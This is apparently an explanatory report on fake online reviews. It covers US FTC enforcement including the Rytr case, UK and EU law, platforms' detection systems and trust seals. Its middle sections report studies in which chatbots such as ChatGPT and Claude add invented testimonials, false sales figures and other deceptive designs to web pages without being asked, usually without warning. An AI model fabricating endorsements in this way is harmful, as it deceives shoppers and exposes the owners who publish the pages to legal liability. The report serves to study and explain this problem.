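Ferguson accepted that existing law can hold a supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use it to deceive. His example was *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name, knew that the licensee was misleading buyers, and did nothing. Rytr's records contained the subscribers' totals. The FTC could have tried to prove that Rytr saw these totals, or should have, and kept supplying the accounts responsible, but its complaint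 did not allege this. Such a case would have been narrower, with a narrower remedy such as monitoring heavy users.

Shortly before the Rytr case, the FTC had accepted a knowledge test for suppliers. Its draft Impersonation Rule would have covered anyone who supplied the means to impersonate a business, but commenters warned that this would catch unwitting suppliers. The FTC removed the provision and in 2024 proposed a new one limited to suppliers who knew or had reason to know that their products would be used for impersonation.

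Some older tools would have been easier to attack than Rytr, because their suppliers advertised deceptive uses and could hardly claim not to know what customers would do with them. Mathur and colleagues' *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) examined about 11,000 shopping websites and the companies that supplied their features. One supplier advertised that its plug-in "will create fake orders of the selected products", so that shoppers would see notices of purchases nobody had made. Another, Boost, had a page titled "Fake it till you make it".

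### Setting the order aside

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, required the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, cancelled the Rytr order in full. Rytr consented and gave up its procedural rights, so nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping the order.

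Cancelling a settlement in this way is unusual. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the 2024 dissents laid the groundwork for the decision. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners accepted the means and instrumentalities doctrine as valid and recognised at least three situations in which it may apply.

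| Situation | Earlier example | Why the FTC said in 2025 that Rytr did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Giving sellers deceptive marketing material | A manufacturer that sent shops misleading list prices | The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself created such material, or that anyone used it |
| Supplying a product that is inherently deceptive | Punchboards | A user could turn a draft into an honest review |
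| Supplying a product with lawful uses to somebody known to be deceiving people | The clockmaker in *Waltham Watch* | The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, of any deceptive use |

The reasoning about knowledge is convincing, but the rest depends on a generous reading of the complaint. In its unfairness charge, the FTC accused Rytr of having "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews", which is close to the allegation the commissioners said was missing. They also said the complaint acknowledged legitimate uses, including "creating an editable first draft of a review", but the paragraph they cited says only that the software generated detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort.

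The commissioners found that the complaint's unfairness claim lacked facts showing that consumers were likely to be injured or that any harm would outweigh the benefits of a new writing tool.

Holyoak complained in 2024 that settlements let the FTC advance theories that a court would probably reject. The cancellation also bypassed the courts, so no judge has ruled on either side's view of Rytr, and later commissioners could return to the 2024 position. For now, a company selling a similar feature faces little risk of FTC action unless there is evidence that it knew what its customers were doing.

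The FTC's staff sent the ten warning letters about the Reviews Rule on the same day the agency cancelled the order. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a shift in enforcement from the companies that make the tools to those that publish the fakes. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the agency considers it inconsistent with the law to condemn a technology simply because people could misuse it. Some lawyers had objected from the start, and Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* criticised both 2024 theories.

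### Testimonials nobody asked for

Rytr's subscribers asked for reviews, but *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people ask only for a web page that sells more. Twenty people with some knowledge of programming used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop with its own sneaker, "The Schu". Ten made a product page and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the results, in neutral words such as "we need to get more people to buy our product".

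The researchers excluded anyone who named a design feature or used words like "force", so the methods came from ChatGPT. They looked for deceptive designs, which are features that steer or mislead visitors against their interests. Fourteen of the 20 first drafts had none, but all 20 final pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine.

None of the first drafts contained an endorsement or testimonial, but the researchers counted 11 in the final versions. If each was on a different page, 11 of the 20 pages had one, though with so few pages the underlying rate could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The shop had no customers, so every testimonial was made up. ChatGPT also suggested the message "Over 10,000 units sold!" for a shoe that did not exist, and explained that a large number may prompt people to buy because they often follow what others buy.

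ChatGPT gave no warning in 16 of the 20 conversations. In one conversation, it told the user to change the review text to reflect real customer feedback "if available", which could suggest that the invented text was acceptable until then. In another, it proposed loyalty points "even if imaginary for now".

When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly to invent new kinds of deceptive design, it displayed a warning and then produced eight. The warning seems to have depended on the wording of the request, so people who didn't know they were getting something deceptive were the least likely to see one.

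Most participants were content with their pages. Nine of the 20 considered the design morally acceptable, including one who remarked that the page "invents fake reviews". Four objected on moral grounds, mainly to the false reviews and the pressure on visitors. But participants were building pages for an imaginary shop and were told not to edit the code by hand, so a real owner might have noticed the invented customers and deleted them.

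The researchers also gave the prompts from five of the conversations to two competing models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two pages' worth of endorsements, as many as ChatGPT had from the same prompts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced none. Only Claude warned explicitly about ethics and the law, in one of the five conversations. Gemini's pages were simpler, and it sometimes recommended changes without making them, so its better score may partly reflect weaker coding.

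OpenAI's usage policy at the time prohibited using its products to deceive others intentionally, for example with false reviews. Krauß and colleagues consider several of the generated pages direct violations. But the policy is addressed to users, and a user who does not notice an invented testimonial is not deceiving anyone intentionally. OpenAI could ban an account that misused ChatGPT, but the policy did not stop the software from adding fakes to the pages of users who did not intend to deceive anyone.

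### What the 55.8 percent figure counts

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Deception at Scale*. They asked four 2025 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to generate 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a deals banner. Each model made each part six times under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,080 items. A second study with other instructions brought the total to 1,296.

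In the first study, 603 items (55.8 percent) contained at least one deceptive design. The rate ranged from 46.3 percent for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 72 deal banners had at least one deceptive design, compared with about 6 percent of the search panels.

The 55.8 percent figure is not a rate of fake reviews. Chen and colleagues saw no endorsements like those Krauß and colleagues had found, and they rarely saw other social proof, such as notices about what other shoppers were doing. They think testimonials naturally belong on whole pages rather than in a shopping cart or a search panel.

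The largest category was visual steering. About a fifth of all instances used colour to influence people, for example a red button meant to create urgency. Another tenth involved missing information, such as a sign-up form with no privacy policy. People could reasonably disagree about whether a red button deceives anyone. The researchers used an established classification, had three people label each item, and counted only the designs on which at least two agreed. They also asked each model to explain its choices, because the same colour can be innocent or manipulative.

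The study's main figure leaves out one source of false content. One of the 15 parts was a display of user ratings, and the instructions prohibited placeholder text. There was no real shop, so any ratings and comments in those 72 displays had to be made up. Chen and colleagues evidently did not count this as fake endorsement, which is fair because the instructions left the models no alternative. Small business owners probably give similar instructions when they ask for a page that looks finished.

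| Instructions | Share of items with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| *First study: four models, 15 parts* | |
| No priority stated | 52.5% |
| Business goals, such as maximising sales | 68.3% |
| Usability, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks | 46.7% |
| *Follow-up comparison: two models, six parts* | |
| No priority stated | 54.2% |
| Usability | 56.9% |
| "Avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns" | 48.6% |
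| A list of what counts as deceptive | 45.8% |
| Twelve human values, such as trust, privacy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The increase from business goals is the most reliable result, and it agrees with what happened when Krauß and colleagues' participants asked for more sales. The reductions are less certain because the usability instructions made no statistically significant difference in the first study, and the differences among the five sets of instructions in the follow-up could also be due to chance. The average also doesn't show that the human-values instructions helped a lot with Gemini but hardly at all with DeepSeek.

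Both experiments used models that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would do. A model that builds a better page could add more testimonials or fewer, depending on how its developer trained it.

### Invented customers on live websites

Laboratory pages never reach customers, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, found signs of the same habit on real websites. Language models tend to reuse the same few names when they invent a person. When asked for a fictional expert, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, used the name Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. When asked for a pair, it used her and Marcus Chen in 23 percent of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Aris Thorne, and OpenAI's models favoured Elara Voss.

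Brzozowski and Chung then searched the web for these names and found them on commercial websites, listed as satisfied clients, course reviewers and staff. One clinic listed Elena Vasquez, Amara Okonkwo and Sarah Chen as its practitioners, with portraits from the free stock-photo site Unsplash.

A name like Marcus Chen is weak evidence of fabrication on its own, because real people have that name. The researchers looked for anyone with the stated name in the stated job and found nobody. They consider the stock portraits unambiguous proof of fabrication, but a stock portrait proves only that the picture doesn't show the named person. A real therapist might have used a stock photo, or the site might be a half-finished template for a practice that has never had a patient. All three names appearing with stock portraits is much harder to explain innocently.

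None of this shows what the owners intended. An owner who asked for fake clients and one who asked for a nice home page and never read the result could both end up with a testimonial from Elena Vasquez. The names are also becoming less useful for finding such pages. Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same prompts, and the researchers think Anthropic, which makes Claude, has deliberately suppressed the tendency.

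### Who is liable for a page published unread

Suppose the owner of a new shoe shop in the United States asks a chatbot for a page that will sell more shoes. The chatbot produces a page with three testimonials from invented customers and the line "Over 10,000 units sold!" The owner glances at the colours and puts the page online.

The owner of a web page with fabricated endorsements, client lists or staff has almost certainly broken Section 5 of the FTC Act. The test for deception, as Ferguson set it out in his Rytr dissent, does not require intent to deceive, and it does not matter who or what wrote the words. A first case usually ends in an order to stop.

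The Reviews Rule can also apply to the testimonials. It doesn't require proof of knowledge for creating them, and its "should have known" test for spreading them is easy to meet here, because anyone running a shop that has just opened knows that it has no satisfied customers. Civil penalties are harder to obtain, because they depend on a stricter test of what the owner knew. An owner who didn't read the page therefore has a partial defence against a fine, though a poor one against any other liability. That defence would fail after a warning letter or a customer complaint.

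The Reviews Rule probably does not cover the claim about 10,000 sales, because the claim is neither a review nor a testimonial. It is a false statement under Section 5.

Many owners pay a freelancer or an agency to build the page. If the builder uses a chatbot and hands over invented testimonials, the case looks like the supply of deceptive marketing material, which the FTC still recognised as unlawful when it cancelled the Rytr order. The builder could not avoid liability by arguing that the owner knew the customers were invented, because the clothing company lost with that argument in 1922. Under FTC precedent, the supplier need only have had reason to expect that consumers might be deceived. The FTC could pursue both the builder and the owner. Seventeen of Krauß and colleagues' 20 participants thought the person who wrote the prompts should be responsible for the page, and two blamed the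 shop owner, who had given the instructions.

The case against the chatbot's developer is harder to judge, though in one respect it is stronger than the case against Rytr. Holyoak defended Rytr by arguing that subscribers chose the tone, whether a review was favourable and whether to post it. The shoe-shop owner chose only whether to post, and the software made up the customers without being asked. But a general chatbot has many legitimate uses, and its developer does not usually know which pages go online or whether the owner has replaced the sample text. On the FTC's 2025 reasoning, a case would probably fail because the developer lacked this knowledge.

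A service that builds and hosts the website would be more exposed to liability than a company that only supplies a chatbot. It knows that the page is going online, often within minutes, and it can check whether its own software wrote the published testimonials. If it also advertised pages with ready-made customer testimonials, it would begin to resemble the seller of the fake-order plug-in.

Chen and colleagues recommend that developers build human values into their default instructions and show users a checklist for high-risk parts of a page. For testimonials, the software could take a simpler precaution by leaving a marked gap for a real customer's words and blocking publication until the owner fills or deletes it. The page would look less finished, which may be why the models in these experiments tended to fill the space.

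## Britain's ban on fake reviews and the platforms' detection systems

Since 6 April 2025, when the consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect, British law has required anyone who publishes reviews to take steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business that doesn't. The US Reviews Rule, by contrast, exempts a site that merely hosts fake reviews.

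### What the Act bans

The Act's list of automatically unlawful practices includes submitting a fake review or commissioning somebody else to write one. A review is fake if it is presented as reflecting a person's genuine experience but does not. The list also covers reviews that conceal a payment or other incentive, and reviews published in a misleading way, for example with the bad ones left out. It also bans publishing reviews, or ratings based on them, without taking "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent and remove fakes.

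As in the US rule, the definition depends on the reviewer's experience, not on who or what wrote the words. It isn't limited to review sites, so it probably also covers invented testimonials on a company's own home page. It doesn't cover the press logos, the engineers or the grandfather on the heating company's website, and a regulator would need to use other parts of the Act for those.

The Act also bans offering traders services that supply or facilitate fake reviews. This clearly covers brokers who sell five-star reviews in bulk. Its application to a tool like Rytr's is less clear, because an honest customer could also use the reviews it drafts.

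Publishers of reviews can comply with their duty even if some fakes get through, provided their precautions suit their size and the risk. *CMA targets fake online reviews in expanding consumer enforcement programme*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists as precautions a published policy against fakes, an assessment of how likely they are to appear, and processes for detecting, investigating and acting on them. A business that hires an outside moderator remains responsible. *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*, a briefing by the law firm TLT, notes that a marketplace with thousands of sellers faces a very different risk from a brand that shows only reviews of its own goods. It also warns that an AI-generated summary of reviews can break the law if it plays down the bad ones.

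The CMA can decide, without going to court, that a business has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher.

### How EU and US law differ

EU law has banned fake reviews since 28 May 2022, when two additions to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's list of banned practices took effect. One prohibits submitting or commissioning false reviews or endorsements to promote products. The other prohibits traders from saying that reviews come from people who bought or used a product unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. A site that makes no such claim avoids the second ban, but a separate rule requires it to tell readers whether and how it checks.

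| Conduct | Britain | EU | US Reviews Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or commissioning a fake review | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Hiding a reward for a review | Banned | Not listed by name, but may be a misleading omission | Banned outright only if the reward depends on a good or bad review |
| Publishing reviews without checks | Banned | Banned if the site says the reviewers are real customers | Hosts exempt |
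| Buying fake likes | The entry on reviews does not mention them | Banned as false social endorsement | Banned if the buyer knew or should have known |

Britain therefore requires the most of review sites. Under the EU version, a site that says more about its reviewers has to check more, so it can reduce its duties by promising less.

### Promises from Google and Amazon

Before it had these powers, the CMA mostly obtained undertakings, which are formal promises to change. After the marketing firm Total SEO promised to stop writing fake reviews for its clients, those clients received warnings in 2016 that they might be breaking the law themselves, according to the CMA's *Fake online reviews*.

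The larger cases took much longer. The CMA's *Online reviews* shows that the regulator began examining several major websites in May 2020 and opened formal cases against Amazon and Google in June 2021. Google signed its undertakings three and a half years later, in December 2024, and Amazon signed after almost four years, in May 2025. Neither company paid a fine because the cases had started under the old law.

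Both companies agreed to improve how they detect fake reviews and to punish the businesses and reviewers responsible. Amazon also promised to act against what the CMA calls catalogue abuse, in which a seller attaches the reviews of a successful product to a different one. For example, headphones might show a five-star rating when most of the reviewers had bought a phone charger. Amazon's undertakings cover only its British store.

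After the new law took effect, the CMA checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 of them in July 2025. The CMA says 90 percent of those 54, or about 49 firms, made changes. Its *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026), a blog post from April, describes the changes as improvements to the firms' policies. A site can quickly rewrite its policy without removing any fake reviews, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence about how many it now publishes.

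### The five companies under investigation

On 26 March 2026 the CMA opened its first formal cases on reviews under the Act. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* names five established businesses and describes what the CMA suspects each of doing.

Feefo collects and moderates reviews for more than 6,500 brands, including reviews that appear on the car-sales site Autotrader. In a case involving both companies, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is looking into whether some one-star reviews that Feefo moderated never appeared on Autotrader and did not count towards the star ratings.

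Hiding a bad review can raise an average more than adding a good one. A car dealer with 40 five-star reviews and 10 one-star reviews would have an average of 4.2. Leaving out five of the one-star reviews would raise it to 4.56. By the formula used earlier for the invented repair firms, the dealer would need 40 fake five-star reviews to get the same result. The CMA has not said how many reviews it thinks were missing from Autotrader.

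The CMA is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity, which runs 46 crematoria, asked staff to write positive reviews of them. The CMA's *Dignity* (2026) warns readers not to assume that the company has broken the law. The CMA also wants to know whether the rating system of the food delivery service Just Eat inflated the stars of certain restaurants and grocers. Pasta Evangelists may have offered customers discounts on future orders for leaving five-star reviews on delivery apps, without the offer being disclosed.

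Only the Dignity case involves reviews that might be fake in the Act's sense. The Pasta Evangelists reviews presumably came from customers who had tried the food, and the missing Autotrader reviews would have come from real buyers. The CMA's description of the cases does not mention AI.

The CMA had planned an update on its five review cases for September 2026. On 14 October, Emma Cochrane, who runs its consumer protection work, wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) that the CMA was still pursuing all five and expected to give a further update in the coming months. By then it had settled none of them, but had settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025. Cochrane also explained that a business can commission reviews without paying for them, for instance by asking its staff.

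A fine of up to 10 percent of turnover is easier to impose on a company with an office and published accounts, and all five have both. Pasta Evangelists reported turnover of £33.2 million for 2024, so its maximum fine would be about £3.3 million. The people behind C'est La Vie have never come forward. Against sellers like them, the duty on publishers may be more useful, because a review site is easier to find. But ghost stores already have poor ratings on Trustpilot, and much of their praise is on their own websites.

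### Can anyone recognise a generated review?

The CMA advises shoppers to be wary of reviews that seem too slick or perfectly written, and to trust their instincts. Little experimental evidence supports this advice.

In their study of language models as "hidden persuaders", Meng and colleagues (2025) mixed genuine product reviews with generated ones. People classified the reviews correctly 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Language models did no better, and some did worse. People and models made different kinds of mistakes.

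If 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, a shopper who judges fake and genuine reviews with the same 50.8 percent accuracy would call about 51 fakes and 443 genuine reviews suspicious. About one in ten of those suspicious reviews would be fake, the same proportion as in the whole batch, so the shopper's suspicion would barely help to identify fakes.

People were poor at spotting fake reviews even when other people wrote them. In 2011 Ott and colleagues paid strangers to invent reviews of Chicago hotels and mixed them with genuine ones. Three student judges were between 53 and 62 percent accurate, while a program trained on labelled examples was nearly 90 percent accurate. In 2022 Salminen and colleagues ran a similar comparison using reviews from GPT-2, an early language model. Their trained classifier was almost perfect, and people again did badly.

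These results conflict less than they seem to. A trained classifier does well when the fakes it judges come from the same source as those it learned from. Meng and colleagues instead asked general-purpose language models to judge. A review site has a harder task than the researchers did in 2011 or 2022, because it does not know which model or prompt a faker is using, and the faker can change both.

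Reviews are also short, with Trustpilot's 33-word average coming to fewer than 200 characters. OpenAI offered a general tool for detecting generated text, but warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters. Even on longer passages, it recognised only 26 percent of generated text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023. Newer detectors are probably better, but 33 words can't contain much evidence of authorship.

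Even a perfect detector of AI text could not reliably identify fake reviews, because a customer with limited English may use a chatbot to write up a real complaint, and a faker can write an invented one by hand. Yelp filtered nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Yelp Escalates Content Moderation Amid AI, Scam Surge*. Some of them may have come from real customers.

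### Accounts, devices, timing and purchases

Platforms therefore check more than a review's text. Amazon says its models use thousands of data points, including an account's links to other accounts, its sign-in activity and its review history. In a separate description of its work in 2025, Amazon says it runs these checks before a review appears and has review data going back to 1995.

The FTC's case against Premium Home Service relies partly on account records of this kind. Device signals provide similar evidence, since 30 accounts that sign in from one phone are unlikely to belong to 30 customers. A sudden burst of praise for a quiet business can also reveal a fake review campaign.

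Honest businesses also get bursts of reviews, for example after a television appearance, and Google's newest response allows for this. When its systems detect a sudden spike of spam reviews, they remove the fakes, pause new reviews of the business, alert the owner and show readers a notice, according to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). Google designed the change partly to counter extortion, in which somebody posts false one-star reviews and demands money to remove them.

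The most promising signal of fake reviews may be the pattern of who reviews what. In 2022 He, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied Amazon products whose sellers they had seen buying reviews, and found that these products were tightly clustered because the same recruits reviewed many of them. A seller can change the wording of a review much more easily than break up the cluster, which takes a supply of reviewers who have never worked for another seller.

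Which? found the same pattern by hand. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* reports that the group set up a fictitious company called Gold Lion Labs and bought reviews for it from a broker. The 19 Facebook profiles that reviewed it had also reviewed 168 other businesses in common. One profile had apparently used a mobile mechanic in west London, a wheel repair service in Texas and a bail bondsman in Connecticut.

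Purchase checks take a different approach by requiring proof of a transaction. Meng and colleagues concluded that review systems without trustworthy purchase checks are now open to automated fraud. A check makes the faker spend money or obtain real customers' order details. But it does not prove that a review is honest, as the refunded buyers on Amazon showed. It also excludes people who have something useful to say but never completed a purchase, such as a homeowner whose electrician failed to turn up.

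*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes an open trade in fake reviews, often conducted through Facebook, that uses sophisticated methods to evade detection.

### Ninety fakes and forty-five genuine reviews

A detector can miss fake reviews and flag genuine ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and a detector removes 90 percent of the fakes but also 5 percent of the genuine reviews. It then removes 90 fakes and 45 genuine reviews. A third of the removed reviews are therefore genuine, even though both error rates seem low. Ten fakes remain among the 865 reviews still online.

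The result depends heavily on how many fakes the site has. The second row of the table shows the same detector on a site with few fakes, and the third shows a weaker detector on a site with many.

| Among 1,000 reviews | Fakes removed | Genuine reviews removed | Total removed | Fakes still online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes; detector catches 90% and flags 5% of genuine reviews | 90 | 45 | 135 | 10 of 865 |
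| 20 fakes; same detector | 18 | 49 | 67 | 2 of 933 |
| 200 fakes; detector catches 50% and flags 4.4% of genuine reviews | 100 | 35 | 135 | 100 of 865 |

With only 20 fakes, nearly three-quarters of the removals are mistakes. A platform can make fewer mistakes by requiring stronger evidence before it removes anything, but it will then miss more fakes.

Removing genuine reviews by mistake hurts honest businesses as well as the reviewers. A plumber with 20 reviews will notice the loss of three. Platforms also face legal risk from both sides. The CMA expects them to punish businesses that use fake reviews, while Travers Smith's *Fake reviews* warns that a business may challenge a sanction, arguing that it was wrong and caused serious harm.

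The first and third rows both show 135 removals, so a reader can't tell from that number alone which site has 10 fakes left and which has 100.

### What the platforms' figures count

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million the year before, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), which cites the company's latest transparency report. The article puts the removals at 11 percent of the 70 million reviews submitted that year. Automated systems made 91 percent of the removals, and more than 200 specialists handle the complex cases, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026).

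In March, however, Trustpilot (2026) told the stock exchange that the 7.8 million "included 9% of total reviews submitted in the year". The two percentages are compatible if some of the deleted reviews were older. Nine percent of 70 million is 6.3 million, which would leave about 1.5 million submitted before 2025. On that reading, roughly a fifth of the fakes removed in 2025 had got past the filters in an earlier year.

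The 73 percent rise in removals could mean that there were more fakes, that Trustpilot got better at finding them, or that it began removing reviews on weaker evidence. Trustpilot warned that "bad actors" are using AI to expand their operations, but the totals don't show how many of the fakes AI wrote.

Google says it blocked or removed over 292 million reviews on Maps in 2025 and published more than a billion, so more than a fifth of the reviews people tried to post broke its rules. That count covers every policy violation, including obscene reviews that may be genuine. Google also removed more than 13 million fake business profiles, a category that would include invented firms like Levine Heating and Cooling. Its new email alerts about edits to a listing go only to owners who have verified it, so they would not help the many small firms that never have.

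Amazon's figures are even vaguer. It says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024 and "hundreds of millions" in 2025, so readers can't tell whether the number rose or fell.

Outsiders can count only the reviews that appeared and later vanished. The software company Reviewflowz checked 9,048 businesses on Google Maps in the United States and Europe, but not in Britain, every day for two weeks in August 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* that 1.95 percent of new reviews disappeared within a week. Google's own figure is more than ten times as high, which suggests that it blocks most reviews before they appear. Six brands accounted for about a third of the deletions.

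Even a complete record of deletions does not establish why reviews were removed. One-star reviews were among the most likely to disappear in the Reviewflowz study, but they could have been malicious fakes or genuine complaints that businesses persuaded Google to remove. In April, Google had told businesses not to have staff ask customers to name them in reviews. Reviews that named someone disappeared at 1.01 times the rate of others. Google may not be enforcing its rule, or most customers who name staff may do so unprompted.

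To learn how many fakes remain, someone would have to investigate a random sample of published reviews, or post known fakes and count how many stay up. Which? did the latter on a small scale when it bought reviews for a fictitious company, Gold Lion Labs, while the British Act was still a proposal. A broker placed 19 reviews on Google within a week and 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot within three weeks. The company scored 4.6 on Trustpilot, against an average of 3.6 for its category. Two of the reviewers gave it five stars while writing, in French, that both the company and its reviews were fake.

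The test shows that a broker selling some reviews for as little as £4 could get past the filters used at the time. The share of its reviews that stayed up can't be calculated, because Which? did not report how many the broker had tried to post. Trustpilot said it was constantly working against manipulation and sent the broker a legal demand, after which the broker stopped selling Trustpilot reviews. Facebook removed 18 of the 29 fake profiles that Which? had reported, and the rest more than a month later.

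Estimates of how many online reviews are fake vary widely. When the CMA announced its five cases, it cited research suggesting that up to half are. Trustpilot's figure of around a tenth counts only the fake reviews it found. Both figures could be far off.

### Trustpilot and its critics

Trustpilot's ratings reach people who never visit its website. Business Quarter reports that the marketing firm Seer Interactive, in research for Trustpilot, examined 804,491 answers from four AI platforms in March 2026 and found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. Ireland's consumer regulator advises shoppers to check businesses on independent platforms like Trustpilot.

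Italy's regulator takes a less favourable view of Trustpilot, which it fined €4 million on 23 March 2026 (Italian Competition Authority, *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice*, 2026). It found that the company had failed to check adequately that reviews were authentic, including some it had labelled as verified. One of the provisions it applied is Italy's version of the EU ban on presenting reviewers as real customers without checking.

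The authority also objected to Trustpilot's invitation service, through which a business asks its customers for reviews. Trustpilot promotes the service as a way to reduce false or misleading content, but businesses can choose whom to invite. A restaurant that invites only diners who left a large tip will get a flattering score from genuine reviews. The authority also found that Trustpilot had used manipulative interface designs and had not told consumers enough about how the site works, including which businesses pay for its services.

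Trustpilot strongly disagreed and said it would appeal. It bans selective invitations and says that in 2025 it acted against 454 paying businesses for breaking its rules and ended the subscriptions of 121. It denies that businesses can pay for a better score, citing average scores in Italy of 4.39 for paying businesses and 4.40 for non-paying ones that actively use the platform.

Those averages are reasonable evidence against the charge that Trustpilot favours paying customers, but weak evidence on the point about invitations, because active free businesses can also choose whom to invite. Testing that point would require a comparison with businesses that invite nobody. The 454 cases show that Trustpilot enforces its ban, but not how often businesses break it.

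The Italian finding also matters for the Trustpilot study by Lerman and colleagues, which used verified reviews as its control group. If some of those were fake, the comparison could hide part of the effect they were looking for. Trustpilot removed 15 percent of one-star reviews in 2025, compared with 9 percent of all reviews, so its filters don't seem especially lenient towards abuse. This supports the study by making it less likely that the filters created the apparent increase in hostile reviews. However, the study covered 2023 and 2024, and the 15 percent may include reviews removed for reasons other than fakery.

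Grizzly Research, a short seller, which profits if a company's share price falls, made a more serious accusation. It claimed that Trustpilot created fake profiles to leave negative reviews of companies and then pressed those companies to buy subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Italy fines review platform Trustpilot $4.6 million for misleading consumers; shares slip* (2026). Trustpilot rejected this, and the Italian authority's announcement contains no such finding.

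Trustpilot does act on outside tips. Silverman (2025) recounts in *A global scam network used fake reviews to lure customers* that Trustpilot deleted the reviews of a scam network based in Pakistan after reporters asked about it. Trustpilot also puts warnings on the profiles of persistent offenders, and had 10,338 active in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. A warning does not necessarily lower the score. Which? found one business with an alert for misleading behaviour that still had 4.9 stars from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed anything else had left 91 percent of its five-star ratings.

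### Sitejabber's furniture seller

In late 2024, the FTC accused Sitejabber, a review platform that describes its service as AI-enabled, of creating misleading ratings itself. Sitejabber offered client businesses a tool that asked shoppers, as they paid, about their shopping experience "so far". The FTC alleged that Sitejabber then displayed the answers as reviews and included them in the businesses' star ratings, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*.

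One online furniture seller had 83,153 reviews averaging 4.72 stars. More than 98 percent of them came from a survey that shoppers answered when they paid, before they had received the furniture. Without the survey reviews, the seller would have had 1,443 reviews averaging 2.19 stars. The figures imply that the survey reviews averaged about 4.8 stars.

No detection system would have caught these reviews, because the reviewers were real people with ordinary accounts who had just made a purchase and wrote nothing untrue. Readers could learn what the ratings measured only by hovering over the review count and finding further notes on the profile page.

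The FTC charged Sitejabber under Section 5 with deceiving consumers and with giving its clients the means to do so, since clients could show the ratings on their own sites and in search adverts. Ferguson, who had dissented in the Rytr case two months earlier, supported this one because the practice served "no purpose other than to deceive consumers". The conduct did not fit the Reviews Rule, which had just taken effect, so the FTC could not seek civil penalties. Sitejabber settled and paid nothing. The order bars it from falsely representing that ratings reflect the views of customers who received the product.

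## Seals, registers and identity checks

A buyer who distrusts reviews can look for signs that an organisation has checked the business itself. Such a check can establish whether the business exists, who controls it, or whether its claims about itself are true. Most services establish only that it exists or who controls it. C'est La Vie won customers with claims that most services would not have checked, such as 29 years in Birmingham and a bereaved owner.

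| Check | Does the business exist? | Who controls it? | Is what it says true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy seal on a website | Not its purpose | No | Only what it says about personal data |
| Website certificate naming a company | Yes | No | No |
| British company register | Yes | Yes, for most companies since 2026 | No, though the date of formation is there |
| US state company registers | Yes | Usually not | No |
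| Marketplace checks on sellers | Yes | In part | Only contact details |
| Independent security audit | Not its purpose | No | Yes, on security, if the auditor does the work |

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe's privacy seal was the best-known trust seal of the 2000s, and Microsoft and eBay both displayed it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. He compared TRUSTe's member list with SiteAdvisor's ratings for about half a million of the most visited websites, according to a large American internet provider. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The company's software entered a different email address in each web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware.

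Of the 924 certified sites, 50 failed, or 5.4 percent. Among uncertified sites the figure was 2.5 percent.

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17 percent) had the seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38 percent). A visitor who knew those figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

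Sites with sign-up forms and downloads can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than simple pages, and they might also be more likely to seek certification. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison among only those sites, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. The difference also remained after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity.

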